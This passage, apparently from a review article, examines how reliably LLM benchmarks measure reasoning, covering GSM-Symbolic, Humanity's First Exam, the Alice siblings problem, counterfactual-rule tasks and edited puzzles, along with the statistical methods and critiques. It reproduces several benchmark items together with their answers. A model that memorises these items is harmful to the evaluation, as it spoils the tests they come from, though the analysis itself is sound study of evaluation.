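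Suppose the 70 losses and 30 gains came from these 20 templates, with 45 of the losses on one template and the other 25 spread evenly. The gains come from two templates, with 15 each. The template with 45 losses will be missing from 36% of the resampled sets (0.95 to the twentieth power), and in most of those the drop disappears, so the 95% interval includes zero. An ordinary McNemar test on the same 1,000 answers would still give a p-value of 0.00008, because it would treat the 45 failures on one template as independent.

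Resampling adds no new information, and with very few templates even the corrected interval tends to be too narrow. Writing more templates helps more than generating more examples from the existing ones.

### Repeated runs and different variants

A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

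Suppose that the model in the example above always gets 80 of the 100 original items right and has an even chance on each of the other 20, for an average accuracy of 90%. Two runs of the unchanged questions would then differ in correctness on 10 items on average. That is as many as changed between the originals and the variants, so variation between runs could account for all ten changes.

To control for noise, testers can run the original questions at least twice and compare the flip rate between those runs with the flip rate after the questions are altered. Only flips above the rate between identical prompts count as evidence of sensitivity to wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses the same kind of check by running a test on two samples of one model, where the true difference is known to be zero. If the alteration is meant to test something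 more specific than wording, such as the effect of a patient's gender, the tester also needs a neutral paraphrase for comparison.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces run-to-run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that this noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy would need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach *p* < 0.05. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

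However, repeating questions reduces the variance only up to a point. In one example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from having a limited set of questions.

Many testers instead set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A model that is right 60% of the time at the normal setting may be right every time at zero, while one that is right 40% of the time may always fail. This removes the variation between runs, but a small shift in wording could now turn a consistent success into a consistent failure. Both versions should be run at the same temperature. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are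 broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in tests by the research group Epoch AI, one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, depending on the configuration.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates these sources of variation in a single formula. For one model, with *N* original items, *V* variants written separately for each, and *R* runs of each variant, it reduces to approximately:

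variance of the average score = (item variance)/*N* + (variant variance)/(*N* × *V*) + (run variance)/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

More runs shrink only the last term, more variants shrink the last two, and only more original items shrink all three. If the variants are instead a few general instructions applied to every question, the formula gains another term, the variance between instructions divided by *V*, which adding questions does not reduce. Messing's simulations show that ordinary confidence intervals then become less reliable as the test grows, because they narrow around a score that depends on the chosen wording.

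The effect of prompt wording varies by task. On MMLU questions, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance to prompts, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of answers, while repeated sampling explained 11%. For fluency, prompts explained 4% and sampling 34%. A tester therefore has to measure these proportions in a small pilot rather than take them from another study.

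### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, uses consistency as its main score. It has 544 simple text and image prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models from leading developers.

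Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on this strict family measure. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6% on families.

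A family counts as failed if even one of its 16 answers is wrong, so some drop in the score is inevitable and it needs a baseline. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The observed score was 85.8%. For Astra, the same calculation gives 70%, and the actual score was 92.4%. The top models therefore did far better than they would have with independent errors. The observed 85.8% is close to 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, but that is the baseline for only one attempt at each of the four prompts.

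This is probably because each model's mistakes are concentrated in a few prompts or families. If all of them fell in families that the model failed completely, its family score would equal its single-attempt score of about 97%. The real scores lie between the two extremes. The gap between 97% and 86% shows that a user cannot count on a correct answer every time. It is not evidence that small changes confuse the models, because a family also fails when the model gets one of four attempts at an unchanged prompt wrong. With 136 families, a score near 86% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

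The exam's questions are also unrepresentative of simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary reader. Even a prompt that all five models answered correctly 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of producing an error in those 20 attempts, so some questions pass the filter because of chance errors. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, but that progress is harder to interpret because questions chosen for earlier models' failures tend to look easier on a fresh test, even if the models have not improved.

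Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, below the leading models. Vision accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. More reasoning time reduced these errors much less than errors with text and symbols, so most of the unreliability the exam found came from reading pictures rather than from handling reworded sentences.

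## Do models still solve school mathematics when names, numbers or clauses change?

The best-known test of altered school mathematics problems is *GSM-Symbolic*, which first circulated in October 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made thousands of variants of 100 GSM8K questions and argued that language models probably do not reason logically. Other researchers have since challenged the paper's statistics, its choice of numbers and its distractor clauses.

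### Turning a question into a template

In one GSM8K question, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. The question is how many balls were in the tube. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14.

Apple's template replaces the names and numbers with slots, and a program fills the slots at random. The last column shows one possible result.

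| Slot | Original | Allowed values | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | Any name on a list | Maya |
| Relative | Nephew | Nephew, cousin or brother | Cousin |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 20 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 35 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 15 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 160 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

The program keeps a set of numbers only if the toys add up to the total, as they do here (20 + 35 + 15 + 90 = 160). Only the names change in the wording, and the solution is always to add three numbers and subtract the sum from the total.

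Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 questions from each template, making 50 sets of 100 questions. They read ten examples per template and re-read any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They then tested four OpenAI models and 21 fairly small open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight solved problems and asked the model to think step by step.

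### Which changes lowered scores

Apple also made harder versions by adding clauses that, unlike a change of name, require more calculation. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18.

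| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

GPT-4o's and Llama3-8b-instruct's scores barely changed when the names and numbers did. o1-preview scored slightly higher on the longer questions than on the standard ones, which hints that differences of two or three points mean little here.

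Changing only the names barely reduced accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues published separate results for each kind of change in six small models. With only the names changed, average accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the original score to 2.8 points above it. With only the numbers changed, it ranged from 5.3 points below to 1.5 points above. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would harder arithmetic in the new versions.

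Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They argue that the scores of a solver with this ability would not vary so much between sets of questions that need the same steps. Gemma2-9b scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. They also cite as evidence that scores fell on longer questions, and fell much further when they added an irrelevant clause. They hypothesize that models reproduce reasoning steps seen in training, a process that "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic.

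The variation between sets is weak support for this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) point out that a solver who always chooses the right steps but sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes will also score differently on different sets. If a model has the same chance *p* of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). For Gemma2-9b-it, at 79.1%, that is 4.1 points, which is more than the measured standard deviation of 3.0.

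The formula also predicts more variation as accuracy falls towards 50%, so Ivanova and colleagues reject Apple's view that the growing spread on longer questions is a sign of pattern matching. The formula correctly predicts that the spread grows, but it is less clear whether it accounts for the size of the spread. With two clauses added, it gives 4.9 points for Gemma2-9b-it, while the measured spread was 6.0.

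Accuracy should fall when a question needs more steps, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If every added clause required the same number of equally reliable steps, each clause would multiply accuracy by the same factor. Gemma2-9b-it kept 86% of its accuracy after the first added clause, so it would have scored about 59% after the second, but it scored 41.8%. We would expect this steeper fall if Apple's hypothesis were right, but Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a clause does not always add exactly one step, so the second clause may have added more work than the first.

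### Is the drop statistically significant?

Ivanova and colleagues had only each model's overall scores when they published their critique in November 2024. They used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's score on the 100 originals with its score on the 5,000 variants. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

This test probably understates the evidence for a drop, because it treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions instead of pairing each variant with its original. Two of its four significant results, one of the three drops and the only improvement, also look doubtful. Apple's table gives Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it, a version with further training, the same score on the variants to a tenth of a point and the same standard deviation. The two versions of Llama3-8b match in the same way. These matches suggest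 a copying error.

Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a general trend. They took only the largest and latest model from each family, seven of the 25, because related models tend to make similar mistakes. This group did worse on the variants, and the difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The evidence was somewhat weaker when they chose the smallest models instead.

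In an appendix to the version of Apple's paper published in 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues object to the Fisher test because it assumes that each answer is an independent trial with the same chance of success. They instead use a one-sample *t*-test to compare a model's 50 scores on the variant sets with its one score on the originals. They report significant differences for the vast majority of models, but not for GPT-4o or Llama3-8b.

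This *t*-test has the opposite fault, because it treats the original score as exact. Gemma2-9b-it's 50 scores averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the average is accurate to about 0.4 points (3.0/√50). Measured against 0.4 points, the gap between the average and the original 87.0% looks far too large to be chance. But the 87.0% comes from a single set of 100 questions, and it could easily have been 3 points higher or lower if the writers of GSM8K had chosen other numbers. It is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is still unusual. Mathstral-7b, a small model trained for mathematics, fell from 80.0% to 74.0%, and its original score is only 1.7 standard deviations above its average. The *t*-test gives *p* < 0.001 for both models, and also for o1-mini, whose score rose by 1.5 points.

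Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided both problems by running 20 of the open models again and recording every answer. They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows for some questions being harder than others. Their formula predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In words, the formula is:

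log-odds of a correct answer = general level + adjustment for this template + effect of being a variant

The adjustment for the template accounts for the difficulty that an original shares with its 50 variants, so the last term is the change in a model's odds when it is given a variant instead of the original. To estimate the uncertainty in that term, Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates 2,000 times and refitted the formula each time.

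Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the 5% level, so the effect is probably real for at least some of these models. For the other 12, a test with only 100 original questions could easily have missed a drop of 2 or 3 points.

### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy template cannot produce the question it came from, because the original total, 62, lies outside the allowed range of 100 to 500, and the original answer, 14, lies outside the range of 85 to 200. They had two small models do plain additions of various lengths, and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in the toy question right. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct would succeed 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones that include the original numbers. That 4.5-point gap is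 about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was 0.8 points.

Długosz and colleagues found that the variants had larger numbers than the originals across the whole benchmark, not just in one template. They compared all integers written in digits and found that the share below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged a slight increase but judged it unimportant because the models they checked could handle calculations of that length.

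To see whether the larger numbers explain the lower scores, Długosz and colleagues added a term to their regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = general level + adjustment for this template + effect of being a variant + effect of number size

Number size here is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the integers in the question, so longer numbers count for more. Sophie's question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, comes to 5.1, and Maya's, with 20, 35, 15 and 160, comes to 6.2. The effect of being a variant is now the change in odds between an original and a variant whose numbers are equally large.

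With this term included, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight models. That does not prove that number size caused their drops, because variants tend to have larger numbers. This overlap makes the two effects hard to separate, and either can lose significance because its estimate has become less precise. Changing the prompt provides better evidence. Microsoft's phi-2 still had a significant drop on the variants when Długosz and colleagues only reworded the solved examples, but not when they asked it to write a short program and ran the program to get the answer. This suggests that phi-2 could set up the calculation but not always carry it out.

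Arithmetic errors are a poorer explanation for Gemma2-9b-it's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the equations from its written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over three calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9. Długosz and colleagues found that number size did not account for the drop in the closely related gemma-2-9b, or in Mathstral-7b. They could think of no other cause for the drop in these two models than reliance on patterns from the training data.

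However, both of those drops were significant with the original prompt but lost significance under all four alternative prompts, as did the effects for three of the other six models. Some of the alternatives caused other problems. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, often returned an empty answer when the solved examples had unfamiliar wording. Drops that depend this much on the prompt's layout are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning.

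Długosz and colleagues did not test proprietary or recent models, but in *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) ran GSM-Symbolic on 21 newer open models. Nineteen scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, by at most 6.65 points. This comparison is rough because it does not pair each variant with the question it was made from. Newer models' improvement is much clearer on longer questions. With two clauses added, Gemma2-9b-it had scored 41.8%, while Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model of about the same size, scored 87.9%. Phi-4-reasoning scored 91.1%, slightly more than it scored without the added clauses.

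### Clauses that should not matter

The largest drops came on Apple's GSM-NoOp set, which adds clauses that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

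GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the ordinary variants and 63.1% with distractors. The score fell from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model. Ivanova and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for every model and thought them the most interesting result in the paper.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models by changing the eight solved problems in the prompt. In one experiment, all eight were versions of the question the model was about to answer, with different numbers and no distractor, so the model only had to repeat the same steps. Phi-3-medium scored 30.2%, compared with 29.4% before the change. Two weaker models improved much more, with Mistral-7b rising from 16.2% to 62.5% and Gemma2b from 4.7% to 48.3%. The pattern-matching hypothesis does not easily explain these results. As Ivanova and colleagues remark, the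 stronger models failed to match a pattern that was in the prompt. The extra clause may have led them to treat the question as different.

Some of the added clauses give models good reason to use them. One question asks how much more ten $9 loaves of sourdough cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Apple's answer is $60. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39. The donation does not change any price, but the word "if" makes it a condition of the question, so a careful reader might well conclude that it was meant to affect the answer. The kiwi question gives no such reason, because small kiwis still count toward the total. Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so outsiders cannot count how many of its questions resemble each example.

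A replication in March 2026 tried to separate the two kinds. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions and got 945 usable items. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and it passed only 117 (12.4%). For example, it passed a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the question, but rejected a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers".

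On the unaudited questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in Apple's test. On the 117 audited ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result matters most because the researchers used the version that was current when Apple's paper appeared, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why it did so much better on the audited questions.

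With only 117 questions, many of which share a template, the test could easily miss a true drop of 3 points, but it is very unlikely to miss one of 30. The audit is less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and passed 36% of them, and agreement between the two auditors was low (kappa = 0.32). The drops were indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor selected the clauses, so the result does not depend on using the stricter one. But both auditors are language models and may have kept the clauses that language models find easy to dismiss, so human judges would be a useful check.

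The replication also used different distractors from Apple's, which limits what it can show about Apple's result. If the reviewed baskets really were 2-pointers, the player's total changes and the original answer is wrong, so part of the drop on the unaudited questions came from bad answer keys. Apple's set may have had fewer such faults and more questions like the one about kiwis. The replication does show that loosely written distractors can produce a drop as large as Apple's in a model that handles clear ones well. Until someone audits the original questions, the fall from 94.9% to 63.1% is weak evidence that GPT-4o could not tell what was relevant.

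### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, argue that models are brittle even when problems contain no large numbers or extra clauses. They regard GSM-Symbolic as inconclusive for strong models because GPT-4o handled the new numbers well. Their test, first released in May 2024, uses one short problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

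Each model answered four versions of the problem, with numbers no larger than 6, at least 30 times per version. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. It answered each version 60 times, so run-to-run noise cannot account for this difference. Most other models of the time failed on all four versions. Only GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 averaged more than 40% correct.

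To find out which part of the problem caused the errors, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening statement about Alice's brothers and sisters and changed the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original problem did well on all three questions. The question about girls is the most informative because its answer is also M + 1. The models could evidently do the addition and identify Alice as a girl, yet they did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

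The four versions differ in more than their numbers. Two mention the sisters first and two the brothers, and in some Alice has only one brother or one sister. Both of these features change along with the numbers in the pair on which GPT-4's results differed so sharply. None of this should matter to a solver who understands the family relationships, so the result is still a sign of brittleness, but it may be brittleness to wording as much as to numbers. Testing a single problem also doesn't show how common such failures are, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety as a key limitation.

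Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on a version with friends instead of siblings, in case the original problem had entered the training data. Alice has some male and some female friends, who are all friends with one another, and the question is how many female friends one of the male friends has. The answer is again one more than the number of Alice's female friends.

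| Model | MATH-500 (competition problems) | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Large conventional models averaged well below 20% correct across this problem and two harder ones. The reasoning models did clearly better, but most were still much more accurate with some numbers than with others. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were more consistent and averaged above 70%. Even o1-preview's accuracy varied on a longer problem about two overlapping groups of colleagues, where changing one number raised it from under 60% to over 80%.

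All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. For the models tested, a high score on hard problems did not guarantee success on an easy one. The distilled Qwen model solved 94.3% of a set of competition problems but almost never counted Alice as one of her brother's sisters.

### Rewording a problem without changing its numbers

*MathRobust-LV* rewords problems without changing the numbers, as a teacher might for another class. Kirtane and colleagues took 130 high-school competition problems, half from the standard MATH benchmark and half from a website. They had Claude and Gemini models write four new versions of each, changing the setting, the names and the letters for the unknowns. They checked the 520 rewordings by hand and tested 34 models.

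| Model | Originals | Rewordings | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.69% | 96.92% | −0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.13% | 96.35% | +0.21 |
| Claude Opus | 75.38% | 72.11% | −3.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.21% | 84.81% | −4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.44% | 48.85% | −9.59 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.36% | 63.84% | −11.52 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. GPT-5's drop was equivalent to one of the 130 original problems, each worth 0.77 points. Twenty-eight of the 34 models did worse on the rewordings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every model answered the same questions, and a few unclear rewordings would lower nearly all of the scores. Kirtane and colleagues do not report significance tests. With 130 originals, a drop of 3 or 4 points in one model could be chance, though drops of 10 or more in very small models are harder to attribute to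 chance.

At least one rewording changes the answer. In the original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4*x* more dogs or if *x* of Nate's dogs went to Denali. So (16 + 4*x*)/12 = (16 + *x*)/(12 − *x*), and *x* is 5. In the reworded version, Alice has 16 rare first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of first editions to signed copies would be the same if Alice acquired 4*y* more first editions or if Bob gave her *y* of his signed copies. But a signed copy is not necessarily a first edition. If Alice still has 16 first editions after the gift, the equation becomes (16 + 4*y*)/12 = 16/(12 − *y*), and *y* is 8. The answer key gives 5, so a model that took the text literally would be marked wrong.

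Faults like this are probably rare, since GPT-5's answers matched the key on 96.92% of the rewordings. The strongest models may also infer what the writer meant and answer accordingly. If so, part of the gap between large and small models on this test reflects skill at interpreting imperfect questions rather than at mathematics.

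## Can models follow a changed rule instead of the familiar one?

In the school problems above, the names, numbers and wording change, but ordinary arithmetic still applies. Other tests change the rule (premise-changing variants) or slightly edit a famous puzzle so that it has a different and much easier answer. In both cases, the method or answer that appeared most often in the model's training data is wrong.

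### Eleven tasks with their rules changed

Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks, each with a default version that follows the usual conditions and one or more counterfactual versions that change them. All versions of a task use the same general method but have different correct answers. The tasks include arithmetic, programming, chess and logic, as well as drawing objects upside down, finding chords on a retuned guitar and playing the card game SET with one rule inverted.

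In the addition task, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column that reaches nine carries 1 to the next column. The 7 and the 2 make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The 2, the 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the solver writes another 0 and carries another 1, which becomes the first digit of the answer.

A model might fail because it overlooked a new rule that it could have applied. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question under the same instructions. For base 9, they asked which whole number follows a given one (30 follows 28), and for chess, they asked where the rearranged pieces start.

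The table gives results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program returns | Positions in a list count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
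| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100.0% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Misunderstanding the rule cannot explain most of the drop in addition. Even if GPT-4 ignored the base every time it failed a check, that would explain only about 10 of the 60 points.

The check for programming is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a model could fail it by being poor at tracing programs. The model has to say what very short programs print. For example, a program that prints item 4 of "qrstu" gives "u" in Python, which counts from 0, and "t" if counting starts at 1. They also had GPT-4 write programs, and the share that worked on the first attempt fell from 87.4% to 68.2% when counting started at 1. On the 53 of 164 problems where the standard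 solution does not work under both ways of counting, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

In chess, half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's 53.6% is within 1.5 standard errors of that, although it always correctly identified where the swapped pieces started. The drop in logic is the smallest in the table, but on 81 problems it means fourteen wrong answers instead of one, which is very unlikely to be chance. Wu and colleagues suspect that accuracy in logic stayed high because models could undo the change. If a problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model could change the headphones back to dogs and solve the familiar version.

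### Is the changed rule simply harder?

GPT-4 scored above chance on most of the changed tasks. For example, it got 38.6% of base-9 sums right, far more than guessing would produce. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They think reasoning and reciting can occur together. They also found that models that did well on the default tasks usually did well on the changed ones, so ordinary benchmark scores remain informative.

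They also warn that the two versions may differ in difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may need two steps instead of one, recalling the tune in its usual key and then transposing it. Researchers dispute how far drops like these reflect memory rather than extra work, notably in the argument over letter-string analogies.

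The differences between bases, however, are good evidence that familiarity matters, because difficulty does not easily explain them. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, both common in computing, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so a solver equally practised in every base should find it harder than base 9.

The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6%, but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. One worked example raised accuracy in base 8 to 97.3%, and sixteen raised it in base 9 to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that both scores were still below the 99.9% in base 10. But the gap in base 9 had shrunk from 60 points to about 12, so the score without examples greatly understates what GPT-4 could do.

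The test could also overstate a model's ability to adapt, because the altered conditions may appear in its training data. The drop might be larger under a rule the model had never seen. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt if they had enough time, but they did not test people. The models they tested are now several generations old, and other researchers have since retested arithmetic in unusual bases on newer ones.

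### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

Changing a rule may make a puzzle harder, but an edit can also make it easier. If a model does worse on the easier version, added difficulty cannot be the reason.

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and edited each one by hand to make the answer obvious. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour.

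They cannot. Divided by 3, the three numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting subtracts one from two of the colours and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a remainder in the same way as subtracting one, so all three remainders shift together and always stay different. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two colours would both have a count of zero and therefore the same remainder, which is impossible.

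The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

A model that fails an unpuzzle may be repeating the famous solution, or it may be unable to solve even the easy version. To tell which, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off and all become Chelsea fans, so the answer is again yes. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the retold versions, and the researchers checked them.

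| Model | 97 puzzles: original | Edited | 64 puzzles: original | Edited | Edited and retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

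All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the easier versions, by 13.4 points (o3) to 61.9 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). All nine models tested on the smaller set of 64 questions did better, by 5 to 19 points, when the edited puzzles were rewritten to no longer resemble the famous ones. The improvement for o3 is about three questions and could be chance. The improvement across all nine models is stronger evidence, but they all answered the same questions, so if the rewriting made a few questions clearer, it would have helped every model.

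Resemblance to the original explains only part of the failure. Retelling the questions recovered 9 of the 27 points o1 had lost, and o1 still missed about two in five of the retold questions. Either their puzzle-like form still misled o1, or some answers were less obvious than the researchers intended.

The written solutions are more direct evidence of memory. In 38 of o1's 97 solutions and 76 of GPT-4o's, four annotators found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle and did not apply to the new one. In 22 of its solutions, o1 gave a wrong answer by repeating the original solution almost exactly. A correct answer can also rely on memory. On the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and answered yes without showing how they could do so.

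### One changed word

RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test from ByteDance, makes similar edits to elementary problems. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, had 17 annotators collect simple problems and change a crucial condition in each, using as few words as possible. Each new problem had to require a different approach, so changing only the numbers did not count. The test has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs about images.

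In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Another problem asks how long a boat takes to return after sailing downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, if its speed in still water is 15 km/h. The boat covers 144 km at 18 km/h and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the edited version, the boat drifts downstream instead of sailing, so it covers only 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. When given this version in English, o1 still answered 12 hours.

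| Model | Original text problems | Edited | Edited, with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 27.9% |

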